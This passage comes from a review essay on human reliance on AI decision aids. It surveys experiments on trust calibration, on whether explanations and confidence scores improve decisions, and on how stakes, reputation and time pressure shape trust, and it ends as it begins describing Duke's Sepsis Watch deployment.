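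The method has practical drawbacks. Many workplaces show the advice at once, and a person who has committed to an answer may be slower to give it up. The rates also need a lot of data. Each participant in the hotel review experiment saw eight wrong answers and would have been right at first in only about four or five of those cases, so one person's self-reliance rate is unreliable, although a group's average can be informative. A hospital program that is right 95% of the time would misread 50 of 1,000 scans. If a doctor was right at first about 30 of those, her rate would depend on those 30 scans, and someone would have to establish the correct diagnosis for each.

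A low rate isn't always the person's fault, either. Some of a system's errors follow a pattern that people can learn, but nobody can spot a random error from the advice alone.

### Too much reliance, or reliance in the wrong cases

The usual way of counting overreliance and underreliance can suggest that a person is doing both at once. Suppose a program is right on 90 scans out of 100, and a doctor rejects four of its right answers and three of its wrong ones. She gets 89 scans right, one fewer than if she had accepted every answer, which suggests that she relies on the program too little. Yet seven of her 11 mistakes came from accepting wrong answers, which suggests that she relies on it too much.

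Guo and colleagues resolve this kind of contradiction by separating how often a person relies on a system from how well she chooses when to rely on it. They define her reliance level as the probability that she chooses the system's answer when it differs from her own. They then compare her score with that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and chooses between the same two answers.

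In the earlier example, Doctor A would score 70% by always following the program, which is the baseline. She and the program are both wrong at first on ten scans, so the ideal score would be 90% if the scans contained enough information to settle every disagreement correctly. She could therefore gain up to 20 points by combining her judgement with the program's.

She chose the program's answer on 20 of the 50 disagreements. An ideal decision-maker who could choose it only 20 times would use all 20 on scans where it was right, and would score 80%. Guo and colleagues divide her shortfall as follows, where R is the ideal score, Rᵐ is the ideal score at her own reliance level, B is her actual score and Δ is the possible gain over the baseline:

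reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ)/Δ = (90 − 80)/20 = 50%

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B)/Δ = (80 − 64)/20 = 80%

The total exceeds 100% because Doctor A ends up below the baseline. Doctor B has the same reliance loss, but her discrimination loss is only 20%. Encouraging both doctors to use the program more might recover some of the reliance loss, but Doctor A mainly needs help telling when the program is right.

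Guo and colleagues applied this method to a 2021 experiment in which people answered questions from the American law school admission test with AI help. The original researchers had suspected that explanations led people to rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people relied on it too much, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss in performance came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept, so a warning to trust it less would hardly have helped.

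A second reanalysis, of an earlier study of fake hotel reviews, found that the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' answers. Such an experiment can measure how readily people follow an AI, but it gives them almost no chance to improve on it.

In a third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who gave their own prediction before seeing the AI's came closer to relying on the AI the ideal amount, but they were slightly worse at telling when its prediction was better than their own. Asking people to predict first can therefore change the behaviour researchers want to measure.

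The ideal score is the hardest part to estimate because, outside an invented example, nobody knows how much a scan or a review could reveal about whether the person or the system is right. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper limit by treating every answer in the data as knowable, and a lower limit by grouping similar cases. Their main results use the upper limit, which makes people look worse than they are, though they report that they reached the same conclusions with the lower one. The method also assumes that people choose between their own answer and the system's, so it doesn't suit cases where a doctor settles on a third diagnosis after seeing both.

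### What a trust score is good for

Suppose doctors give one version of a program an average trust score of 5 out of 7 and another version a 6. Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI*, ask what a designer could do with these scores. She could choose the higher-scoring version, but people may trust it too much. Nobody knows what a 5 means, or whether the step from 5 to 6 equals the step from 4 to 5. A 5 may also mean something different for a self-driving car whose failure would make a passenger late than for one whose failure could kill him.

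They argue that even experiments that only compare scores require knowing what the scores mean. This seems too strong. If doctors' average score fell from 6 to 3 after an update, the hospital would have good reason to investigate. But it couldn't tell from the score whether the program had got worse or the doctors had misjudged it, or how to fix the problem.

Benk and colleagues suggest measuring things that designers can act on, such as how useful an explanation is or how well people can challenge an output. In their example, an AI system detects a small wrist fracture, and the patient objects that his hand isn't swollen or painful. The clinician uses the X-ray to explain why such a small fracture might cause no swelling. A researcher could record how long the two take to agree and how the patient's confidence changes. These measures might well help a designer improve the conversation, but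 they can't replace a check of the outcome, because quick agreement is good only if the diagnosis they agree on is right.

*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviews 96 studies that tried to calibrate trust. Most often, researchers compared trust in a more reliable system and a less reliable one, and treated higher trust in the more reliable system as calibration. This shows that people ranked the systems correctly, but they could still trust both far too much. Other researchers calculated how closely trust followed changes in reliability. This is closer to the definition of calibration, but a person whose trust plunges after a small fault may score well on this measure and still be overreacting.

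Another 18 papers compared people's behaviour with an ideal. In one experiment, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images and could either check each image or hand it to an automated aid. They earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the researchers could work out how many images they should hand over. This comparison shows directly whether people rely on the aid too much or too little, but the cause remains uncertain because someone may hand over extra images just to save effort.

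None of the 96 papers reported a field study, and only two concerned medicine. Wischnewski and colleagues had excluded various medical studies that tried to raise trust without comparing it with what the system could do. The missing comparison is worrying because too much trust can harm patients.

More recent studies pay closer attention to behaviour but still disagree about what counts as appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) examined 22 studies and found three competing definitions. Suppose a doctor's first answer and the program's are both wrong, and she sticks with hers. The traditional definition, used in ten studies, counts this as overreliance because she ended up with a wrong recommendation. Schemmer and colleagues' definition, used in another ten, leaves the case out because the program didn't change her mind. The remaining two studies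 looked at whether the technology's influence on people was helpful or harmful. Two studies could therefore report different amounts of overreliance from identical behaviour.

Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings and how often users agree with an AI or switch to its answer don't by themselves show whether reliance is appropriate. They selected only studies with behavioural measures of appropriate reliance, so their review can't show how common such measures are. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, and seven simulated the AI. In most of the studies, researchers could mark the AI's outputs right or wrong, which is often impossible with a chatbot's text.

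### When there is no answer key

In Benk and Sokol's example, a hiker injures his head after an AI tool correctly tells him which path is shorter. He would pass most of these tests. A measure of whether he rightly accepted the tool's answer leaves out his other options, such as waiting for the fog to clear, climbing higher for a better view, turning back or asking a more experienced hiker.

Benk and Sokol argue that calibration needs a stable benchmark as well as a known correct answer, which the hiker has only for the question of distance. The length of a path stays the same, but people's aims can change while they are deciding, and an AI system may cause that change. Someone who asks a chatbot about a job abroad may come away caring more about her salary and less about living near her parents. It is unclear whether a researcher should then judge the advice by what that person wanted before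 the conversation or after it.

The problem's options and goals also have to be settled in advance. Decision theorists call this a small world, as opposed to a large world in which people don't know all the possibilities. Experiments on AI advice usually create a small world by giving participants a question and a list of answers. Benk and Sokol object that this removes the hardest part of many decisions, which is working out what the question should be.

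They also treat trusting advice as only one way of handling uncertainty. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit described several strategies people use to make hard decisions easier, including following a rule, taking small steps and delegating the choice to someone else. Accepting an AI recommendation is a form of delegation. The woman with the job offer could instead take a small step by trying the job for three months, if the employer allowed it. She would then depend much less on the chatbot's prediction, so it would matter less how well calibrated her trust in it was.

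One reply is that calibration only needs a better formal model. Guo and colleagues' method lets a researcher choose how to score a decision, so she could score the hiker by whether he gets home uninjured. A tool that accounts only for distance might then do badly, and following it would no longer improve his score. Benk and Sokol answer that such a model works only after someone has settled the goals and options, which the hiker hadn't done.

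They are right about the single hiker, but the reply works better for large numbers of people. A national park could give the tool to some hikers at random and compare injuries among those with and without it. Nobody would need to know which path was right for any of them, and the count would include people who turned back. Someone would still have to choose which outcome to measure, which is easy for a park but much harder for the job abroad. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer.

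For such decisions, Benk and Sokol would rather judge the process by whether the person's view of the problem reflected her goals and whether she chose a suitable strategy. They admit this is difficult, since most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's decision a success after his head injury, however well he had reasoned. They also don't yet offer a way to score the process, so a researcher who gave up calibration for these decisions would have no ready-made replacement.

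## Do explanations calibrate trust?

When a decision has a right answer, researchers can test whether explanations help people judge a system's output. In most experiments, explanations have had little effect or have led people to accept more of the system's answers, including wrong ones. Explanations help mainly in tasks where people can use them to check the answer quickly, and in those tasks people barely need to trust the system.

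### What an explanation should do

If a diagnostic program gives a doctor only the word "pneumonia", she has to judge the answer by the program's general record. If it also highlights the part of the scan that most influenced the answer, she can judge that particular answer. She has reason to trust it if the highlight is on a cloudy patch in the lung, and to doubt it if the highlight is on a label in the corner of the image. Over many scans, this should lead her to trust the program more when it is right and less when it is wrong.

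*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) suggests that an explanation might also reveal a model's uncertainty. If no feature of a case strongly supports the prediction, the explanation will look ambivalent, which could make the user wary. The paper also mentions a successful use of explanations, which exposed an image classifier that mistook snow for a sign of a husky. That discovery helps an engineer debug the model, but a doctor using a model has to judge one answer at a time.

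Explanations help the doctor only if they look different when the program is wrong, and the difference has to be bigger the more often the program is right. Suppose the program answers yes or no and is right on 84% of scans. Its explanations look sensible for 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. An answer with a sensible explanation is then right 87% of the time, and one with an odd explanation is still right 64% of the time. Unless the doctor has other evidence, she should accept the answer either way. She might still use a weak signal like this to decide when to order another test.

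### Confidence scores and bar charts

Zhang and her colleagues compared explanations with a much simpler aid, the model's confidence. They asked 72 people to predict whether someone in the 1994 American census earned more than $50,000, using eight facts such as age, occupation and marital status. Each participant made a prediction, saw some information from a model, and then chose between the two predictions. Half of the participants saw the model's confidence, given as the number of times out of ten it was right about similar people. The researchers chose equal numbers of cases from five levels of confidence, so the model was unsure in many of them.

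People who didn't see the confidence scores switched to the model's prediction about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. Those who saw the scores switched much more often when the model's confidence was above 80%, and they seemed to switch slightly less often when it was below 60%. Their trust therefore tracked how likely the model was to be right in each case. This held even for participants who had to hand over the decision without seeing the model's answer.

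A second experiment replaced the score with a bar chart showing how far each fact had pushed the prediction towards a higher or lower income. Participants switched about as often whatever the model's confidence, as did people who saw neither aid. Zhang and colleagues compared only nine people who saw the charts with two other groups of nine, so the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. But the effect of the confidence scores was detectable with groups of the same size. The charts also contained a clue to the model's confidence, since the bars on one side outweighed those on the other by more when the model was surer, but participants would have had to add up the bars to find it.

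Neither aid significantly improved accuracy. In the first experiment, participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the model was right 75% of the time. Participants were less accurate than the model at every level of its confidence, including when its confidence was low, so those who rightly doubted the model had, on average, no better answer of their own.

### Do explanations raise joint accuracy?

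Some earlier experiments had seemed more encouraging, because people made better decisions when they saw explanations. But *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. In such a task, explanations can raise accuracy just by getting people to accept more of the AI's answers, and leaving every decision to the AI would raise it further.

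Bansal and his colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants decided whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Everyone who had its help saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. The explanations were highlighted words or sentences for the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions. For reviews, the researchers paid a bonus for accuracy above 90%, which nobody could earn by always following the AI.

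On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words supporting its answer. In all three tasks, people with AI help were more accurate than either the AI or people alone, so there was room for people to correct its errors. But adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing just the answer and confidence in any of the tasks.

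For the beer reviews and law school questions, this average combined two opposite effects. Explanations of the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But for book reviews, the same kind of explanation raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily see the AI's mistakes on these reviews and so learned to rely on it less.

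The law school explanations were unusual because one of the researchers prepared a supporting argument for every possible answer, including the wrong ones. These arguments had nothing to do with how the model chose its answer, so they couldn't expose a flaw in its reasoning. But the test shows that a competent argument for a wrong answer can mislead people, which matters more now that language models can write such arguments for almost anything.

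The researchers also tried to make explanations less one-sided. When the AI's confidence fell below a threshold, participants saw evidence for its second choice as well as its first. They then agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, as the researchers had hoped, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. Even so, with the best version of these explanations, which a researcher had selected by hand, 70% of participants in the beer task called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

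### Clinicians and biased models

People who judge beer reviews online may not know or care enough to study an explanation closely. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results. They then judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

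Each clinician first judged two cases without AI. The next six cases came with a model's predictions, and for three of these the researchers had deliberately biased the model. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations, which were images showing what had influenced the model. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
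|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

This was close to an ideal test of the theory, because the evidence of bias was visible. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed this had good reason to ignore the prediction. Yet explanations recovered only about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may therefore have had no effect, though they could also have recovered more than half of the loss.

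Unlike the beer reviewers, the clinicians showed no sign of relying more on bad predictions because of the explanations. They may not have known how to interpret the explanations. A highlighted area shows which part of the input the model used but not how the model used it, and a busy clinician can usually think of a sensible reason why that part would matter.

Other medical experiments have also found little benefit. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction. Adding a map of the areas that influenced the prediction raised accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, including this one.

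More detailed explanations can coincide with worse decisions. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) reports an experiment in which 28 clinicians diagnosed breast images with a program that was right 81% of the time. At first the clinicians saw only the program's diagnosis, and their accuracy was about 74%. Their accuracy stayed the same when the program added probabilities, but was about seven percentage points lower when the program also marked where the tumour was, with or without extra detail about its confidence in the location. The clinicians' trust in the program did not differ significantly between versions. They all used the versions in the same order, so tiredness may explain some of the decline. They were still more accurate with the most detailed version than without AI.

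### More trust and better trust

Many studies report that explanations increase trust, even though explanations rarely improve decisions. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it. Explainability is therefore associated with about 4% of the variation in trust (the square of the correlation).

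Atf and Lewis also estimate that about 78% of the variation in the studies' results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Based on their figures, the true correlation in a new, similar study could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.4, so the average of 0.196 is a poor guide to what explanations will do in any particular hospital or bank.

More importantly, the correlation measures how much people trust a system, not whether they trust it in the right cases. Suppose a program is right 80% of the time and users rate their trust in each answer on a ten-point scale. One explanation raises trust by one point for every answer. Another raises it by one point for right answers and lowers it by four for wrong ones. The second is far more useful, but its average effect on trust is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4, or zero. A meta-analysis of average trust would count the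 first explanation as a success and the second as a failure.

Atf and Lewis recognise the difference between trust and trustworthiness and quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and her colleagues, who point out that an interpretable model may create distrust. That distrust would be appropriate if the model were bad.

### Explanations that make checking easier

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, and that how well it describes the system's reasoning matters much less. They use this to explain why explanations succeed in some tasks and fail in others.

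Two explanations can look almost the same but differ in how much they help a user check the answer. Suppose someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, and an AI system answers "Ulm" and highlights a sentence in a reliable biography that says so. The user can confirm the answer by reading that sentence. Now suppose someone asks whether a film review is positive, and the system answers "yes" and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The reviewer goes on to complain about the characters and concludes that the film was terrible. To find that out, the user has to read the rest of the review, which she would have done without the system.

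The film review shows how a system can be wrong for a believable reason. A system can also give a right answer with a bad explanation. A person who rejects the answer because of the explanation makes a mistake, and one who only becomes suspicious has to solve the problem herself. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can sometimes reveal an obvious fault, such as a lung cancer program relying on a mark outside the lung, but they think such cases are too rare to help much with most decisions. The clinicians studied by Jabbour and colleagues gained little even when the faults were visible.

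On this account, an explanation doesn't have to be faithful, that is, to describe how the system reached its answer. The AI system might have produced Einstein's birthplace from memory and searched for a supporting sentence afterwards. A reader who trusts the biography could still use that sentence to confirm the answer. An exact list of the numerical weights in a large model would be perfectly faithful but useless to most people who have to make a decision.

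Users can't verify the answers to some questions. Two loan applicants may look identical on paper, yet one may repay and the other default. No explanation of a prediction could show which one will repay, because the outcome depends partly on things nobody knows yet.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. They judge that the explanations let people verify the AI's answers in five of these, and in each of the five, people with AI help outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. In the other 24, they judge that the explanations did not allow this. People with AI help outperformed both in only three of the 24, including Bansal and colleagues' two kinds of task, and in all three they also outperformed both when the AI gave no explanations.

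This perfect split deserves some suspicion, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known. Some of their distinctions are also subtle. For example, two experiments gave people written reasons for answers to questions about long texts, but Fok and Weld count only the one with interactive explanations as allowing verification. Their account would be more convincing if someone used it to correctly predict the results of new experiments.

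### The effort of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested predictions of this kind in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, though Fok and Weld already had those results when they wrote. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that people decide whether to check an answer by weighing the effort against the benefit. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier than solving the problem alone.

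The study tested this with 731 people, who tried to find the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI. An explanation could highlight the AI's path through the maze. An example with invented numbers shows why the explanation's effect should depend on the maze. Suppose the AI is wrong 20% of the time and a participant would spend up to 100 seconds to avoid a mistake. Checking is then worth 20 seconds to her on average. If the reward for a right answer is four times as large, checking is worth 80 seconds.

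| Situation | Time to solve the maze | Time to check the path | Does she check without an explanation? | Does she check with one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze | 12 seconds | 10 seconds | Yes | Yes |
| Hard maze | 60 seconds | 10 seconds | No | Yes |
| Hard maze, confusing explanation | 60 seconds | 40 seconds | No | No |
| Hard maze, larger reward | 60 seconds | 10 seconds | Yes | Yes |

The results followed the same pattern, although real participants don't calculate like this. Explanations did not reduce overreliance in easy mazes. They did in harder mazes, and the reduction was larger when the explanations were easier to follow. Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when right answers earned them more money. In a final study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

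Vasconcelos and colleagues think this explains some of the earlier failures. In a reading comprehension task, following a written explanation takes about as much effort as answering the question. The same may be true of Bansal and colleagues' reviews, which took participants only about 17 seconds each, so highlighted words could save them very little time. But effort can't fully explain the failures. People should have ignored explanations that saved them no work, yet participants judging beer reviews accepted more wrong answers when they saw an explanation. Explanations seem to persuade people as well as help them check answers.

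A maze is also an unusually favourable case, because anyone can see whether a line crosses a wall. Fok and Weld point out that even here the check can only confirm that an exit exists, since a faulty path doesn't prove that the maze has none. They also predict that the check would fail if the question were which of three exits is nearest, because one highlighted path wouldn't show the distance to the other two. The participant would need to see the shortest path to each exit.

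When the check works, a participant who traces the highlighted path accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones, so her reliance looks calibrated whatever she thinks of the system.

### Cited evidence in a quiz tournament

Most of these experiments used models much weaker than current ones. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied more recent AI systems with people who had practice and wanted to win. They organised two tournaments of quizbowl, an academic trivia competition, for 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. Many of the agents used models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are also old by now.

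For some questions, each team agreed on an answer and then saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation. The team could keep its answer, adopt one of the AI answers or think of a new one. Teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Picking one of the two AI answers at random would have been right 59.4% of the time, so the players' own judgment accounted for some of the gain.

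When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often. In one case, one AI agreed with the players' answer with 95% confidence, and another gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players read both explanations, trusted the second AI's "citation more" because it used the text of the question, and switched to its answer, which was correct. Fok and Weld would roughly expect this, since a player can check a cited clue against the question and what she already knows.

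The 12% is only a correlation, because Gor and colleagues did not vary the explanations. Better AI agents may cite more clues, or clues may be easier to cite on easier questions. An experiment that randomly added or removed citations would be a stronger test.

Players were also swayed by explanations that only looked well supported. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the explanations and tested how well each one predicted which explanation players chose and whether the AI's answer was right. Quotation marks predicted players' choices 70% of the time but only weakly predicted a right answer. A separate language model's rating of how well the explanation reflected the question predicted right answers 76% of the time, but players paid little attention to this quality. Citing evidence was the only feature among the best predictors of both players' choices and right answers. A designer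 who adds quotation marks without better evidence might therefore increase players' trust in answers that are no more likely to be right.

This repeats the older finding that explanations can persuade people for reasons that have little to do with whether the answer is right. The recent experiment *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also found no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. Zhang and colleagues' encouraging result for confidence scores held up less well in the tournament. Their scores came from a single model and matched its real accuracy, while the quiz players had to compare scores from different systems. When the players and the AI systems disagreed, choosing the answer with the highest confidence was little better than chance.

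Players also based few of their choices mainly on explanations. One of the researchers watched recordings of the matches and noted why teams changed their answers in 682 cases where at least one available answer was right. The team followed two AI systems that agreed in 55% of the cases, relied on its own knowledge in 34%, and relied mainly on an explanation in only 4.4%. Players may not have voiced every reason, and some may have used an explanation to jog their own memory. The AI systems' past results mattered more when teams decided whether to let one answer without consulting them. A team could silence an AI teammate that kept answering wrongly, and the teammate's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether the team did so.

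## Which circumstances outweigh an explanation?

An accurate, clear explanation can still change nothing. The person may have already decided based on other evidence, have no time to read the explanation, or not be free to act on it.

Suppose a blood test has left a doctor 97% sure that a program's diagnosis is wrong. The program then gives a sensible explanation, of a kind that appears three times as often with right answers as with wrong ones. The chance that the program is right rises from 3% to about 8.5%, so she still reasonably rejects its answer. A colleague who sees 100 patients a day would need 50 minutes to read an explanation for each, at 30 seconds per explanation. And if a hospital's rules require treatment for every patient the program flags, its doctors will treat those patients whatever the explanations show.

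Few studies directly test a good explanation against obstacles like these. More often, studies show how much of people's trust comes from sources other than the explanation, such as the errors they have seen, the maker's reputation or the colleague who passes on the warning.

### What people hear first and what they see

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) compared what people learn about a system beforehand with what they then see of it. In October 2025, 418 British adults each saw an AI system's predictions about 15 skin lesions. Each photograph came with a score for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma, a score for how familiar the system was with such images, and a map of the areas that most influenced the prediction. Participants then rated how much they trusted the prediction and how accurate they thought it was.

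Everyone saw the same kind of explanation, but the researchers varied the introduction. One group saw no examples, one saw two confident predictions, one saw two unconfident predictions, and one saw one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a lot, even though the lesion was the same. The researchers also randomly gave each participant one of five sets of cases, and the system did better on some sets than on others.

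To measure calibration, the researchers calculated the gap between people's ratings and each of several measures of the system's performance, such as its accuracy and the share of melanomas it caught. The table shows what share of the variation between participants each factor explained. For the gaps, this share is an average over the performance measures.

| What varied between participants | Set of cases | Introduction |
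|---|---|---|
| Gap between trust in the predictions and performance | 30.6% | 3.2% |
| Gap between estimated accuracy and performance | 33.1% | 3.1% |
| Gap between general trust in the system and performance | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| Trust in the predictions | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| Estimated accuracy | 6.8% | 5.0% |
| General trust in the system | 0.2% | 2.4% |

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people happened to see influenced them more than the introduction did. The first three rows seem to show this clearly, though part of the difference may come from how calibration is calculated. Suppose every participant rates their trust at 70 out of 100, whatever they see. If the system is right on 9 of the 15 cases in one set (60%) and 11 in another (73%), the gap between trust and accuracy is 10 points for people with the first set and about 3 for people with the second. The set of cases would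 then explain all the variation in calibration, even though nobody had reacted to the cases.

The ratings themselves avoid this problem, and there the cases and the introduction mattered about equally. People's own characteristics mattered more than either. Measures such as their general readiness to trust AI and their familiarity with similar tools explained another 16.5% of the variation in how much they trusted the predictions.

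The introductions had some effect. People who had learned about the distorted photographs differed from people who had seen no examples in their case-by-case trust and, in half the analyses, in how well that trust was calibrated. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no difference. But the researchers describe the changes to the introduction as "subtle", and such small changes can't explain much of the variation in trust, so a blunter warning might have had a larger effect.

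Participants also never found out which predictions were right, so it is unsurprising that Ventura and colleagues found no sign that calibration improved over the 15 cases.

### A run of confident errors

When people do see results, a few bad errors can make them discount good information for a long time. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a betting game. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI system's answer and its confidence. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned the result. The researchers invented the questions so that nobody could look up the answers.

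The confidence scores were normally a good guide. Right answers had scores between 45% and 85%, and wrong ones between 20% and 55%. Someone who had worked out this pattern could expect to judge about 91% of the answers correctly, and people who saw only such scores judged 89% correctly.

Another group saw ten normal answers, then five wrong ones in a row with confidence of at least 70%, then 45 normal ones. Their bets averaged about 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in the group that never saw the bad run, and they judged only 78% of the answers correctly. When the five answers were instead right but had very low confidence, people's bets fell less, but their later earnings fell almost as much.

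A second experiment varied the length of the run of confident errors. A single confident error had no significant effect on bets. From the 19th question onwards, people who had seen no confident errors earned an average of 207 cents, those who had seen five earned 158, and those who had seen nine earned 118.

After the 40th question, people who had seen five confident errors had largely recovered their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They judged 90% of the answers correctly, compared with 92% among people who had seen none. But they were still less willing to risk money, betting 5.3 cents on average compared with 6.8.

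That caution cost them money in the game, but it was reasonable. They could not know that the bad run was over, and a doctor whose diagnostic program made five confident errors in a row would be right to stop and ask why. The participants saw confidence scores rather than explanations, so it is only an inference that people would be as wary of a sound explanation from a system with such a record. The inference seems fairly safe, since an explanation usually takes more effort to read than a number.

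### Stakes

People may also want more from a system when its decision matters more. For *In AI We Trust?*, Ashoori and Weisz (2019) asked 320 people to rate imaginary uses of AI. Each person read about one system that planned meals and one that helped decide a prison sentence. The descriptions varied in six other ways, including whether anyone could understand how the model reached its decision and whether information about its training and testing was available.

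On a scale from 1 to 4, people rated trustworthiness at an average of 2.4 for meal planning, where the stakes were low, and 2.0 for sentencing, where they were high. The average was 2.4 for models that people could understand and 2.1 for those they couldn't, and 2.4 with information about training and 2.0 without it. After allowing for the other factors, the stakes explained about 8% of the variation in these ratings, whether people could understand the model explained 7%, and information about training explained 10%.

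The stakes therefore did not outweigh the promise of an explanation. If the average effects add up, an understandable sentencing model would get about the same rating as an opaque meal planner. The stakes did matter more than understandability (15% and 7%) when people rated whether the use of AI was appropriate and technically sound. But understandability did not matter significantly less when the stakes were high.

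Participants in this study only read a statement that an explanation was possible. They did not see an explanation or rely on a system. The two decisions also differ in more than their stakes. Many participants objected that a machine lacks the empathy or morality to sentence someone, but nobody raised this objection to the dinner decision. A study that varied the stakes within one kind of decision, such as short and long prison sentences, would separate the seriousness of an error from the feeling that a person ought to decide.

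### The user's knowledge and the maker's name

People can trust an AI system because of who made it, even when nobody has explained how it works. *Humans, AI, and Context* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 regular users of Merlin, a free app that identifies birds from photographs and recordings. The users didn't know how the app worked because its developer hadn't published that information. Most trusted it anyway, partly because it had seemed right nine or ten times out of ten and partly because the Cornell Lab of Ornithology had made it. One user said that anyone who wanted to learn about a bird should "just go straight to Cornell".

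But this general trust didn't determine whether users accepted a particular answer. Those who knew about birds considered whether the species was common in the area and whether it was hard to tell from others. They compared their photograph with the app's reference pictures, or looked for the bird after the app had identified its song. A few accepted only answers they could confirm.

Users who knew little about birds often couldn't do this. One said that, as far as they knew, the app had "been perfect", but admitted not knowing enough to spot a mistake. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps to the extent that it lets someone verify the answer, and these interviews suggest that whether it does depends on the reader as well as the explanation. A picture of a warbler's bill is strong evidence only to someone who knows which feature to compare.

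Time pressure could push users towards the app. Some said that if they were on a game show with money at stake, they would use Merlin if they had to answer quickly, but a field guide or other birdwatchers if they had longer. When asked about a sick bird that a vet couldn't identify, some said they would try the app and check its answer elsewhere. Others expected it to fail because sick birds are often young, which makes them harder to identify, and the app's training data probably included few of them.

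The reasons people gave in the interviews may not be their real ones. All 20 interviewees were active users, so the sample probably left out anyone Cornell's name had failed to reassure. To measure the effect of the name, a researcher would have to show the same app to different people under different names.

Companies also judge AI by who supplies it. Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2024) interviewed 71 people in ten organisations that develop, supply or use large language models for *An Empirical Exploration of Trust Dynamics in LLM Supply Chains*. Developers tried to win customers' trust with published research, signed contracts and statements of principle, none of which explains any particular output. One user held back for fear of being sued or looking unprofessional if the AI was wrong: "I'd have to take responsibility for that." An explanation might help such a person catch an error,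 but it wouldn't shift the blame to anyone else.

The maker's identity also complicates research. *eRollin' On Green* (Cech and Wagner, 2019) is a case study of tools that give people feedback on the environmental effects of electric transport. It used action research, in which researchers work alongside the people they study. Participants in such a project may trust a tool because they trust the researchers, and so pay little attention to its explanations. They might read the same explanations closely if a car company had made the tool.

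### Nurses who carried an AI system's warnings

Sepsis is a deadly complication of infection. It is treatable but hard to diagnose, and delay is dangerous. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina developed a deep-learning system called Sepsis Watch to identify emergency patients who had sepsis or were likely to develop it. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch™*, the project team worked with rapid response nurses from the cardiac intensive care unit to settle the details of its use. From 5 November 2018, these nurses reviewed the system's output and passed its warnings to the emergency doctors.

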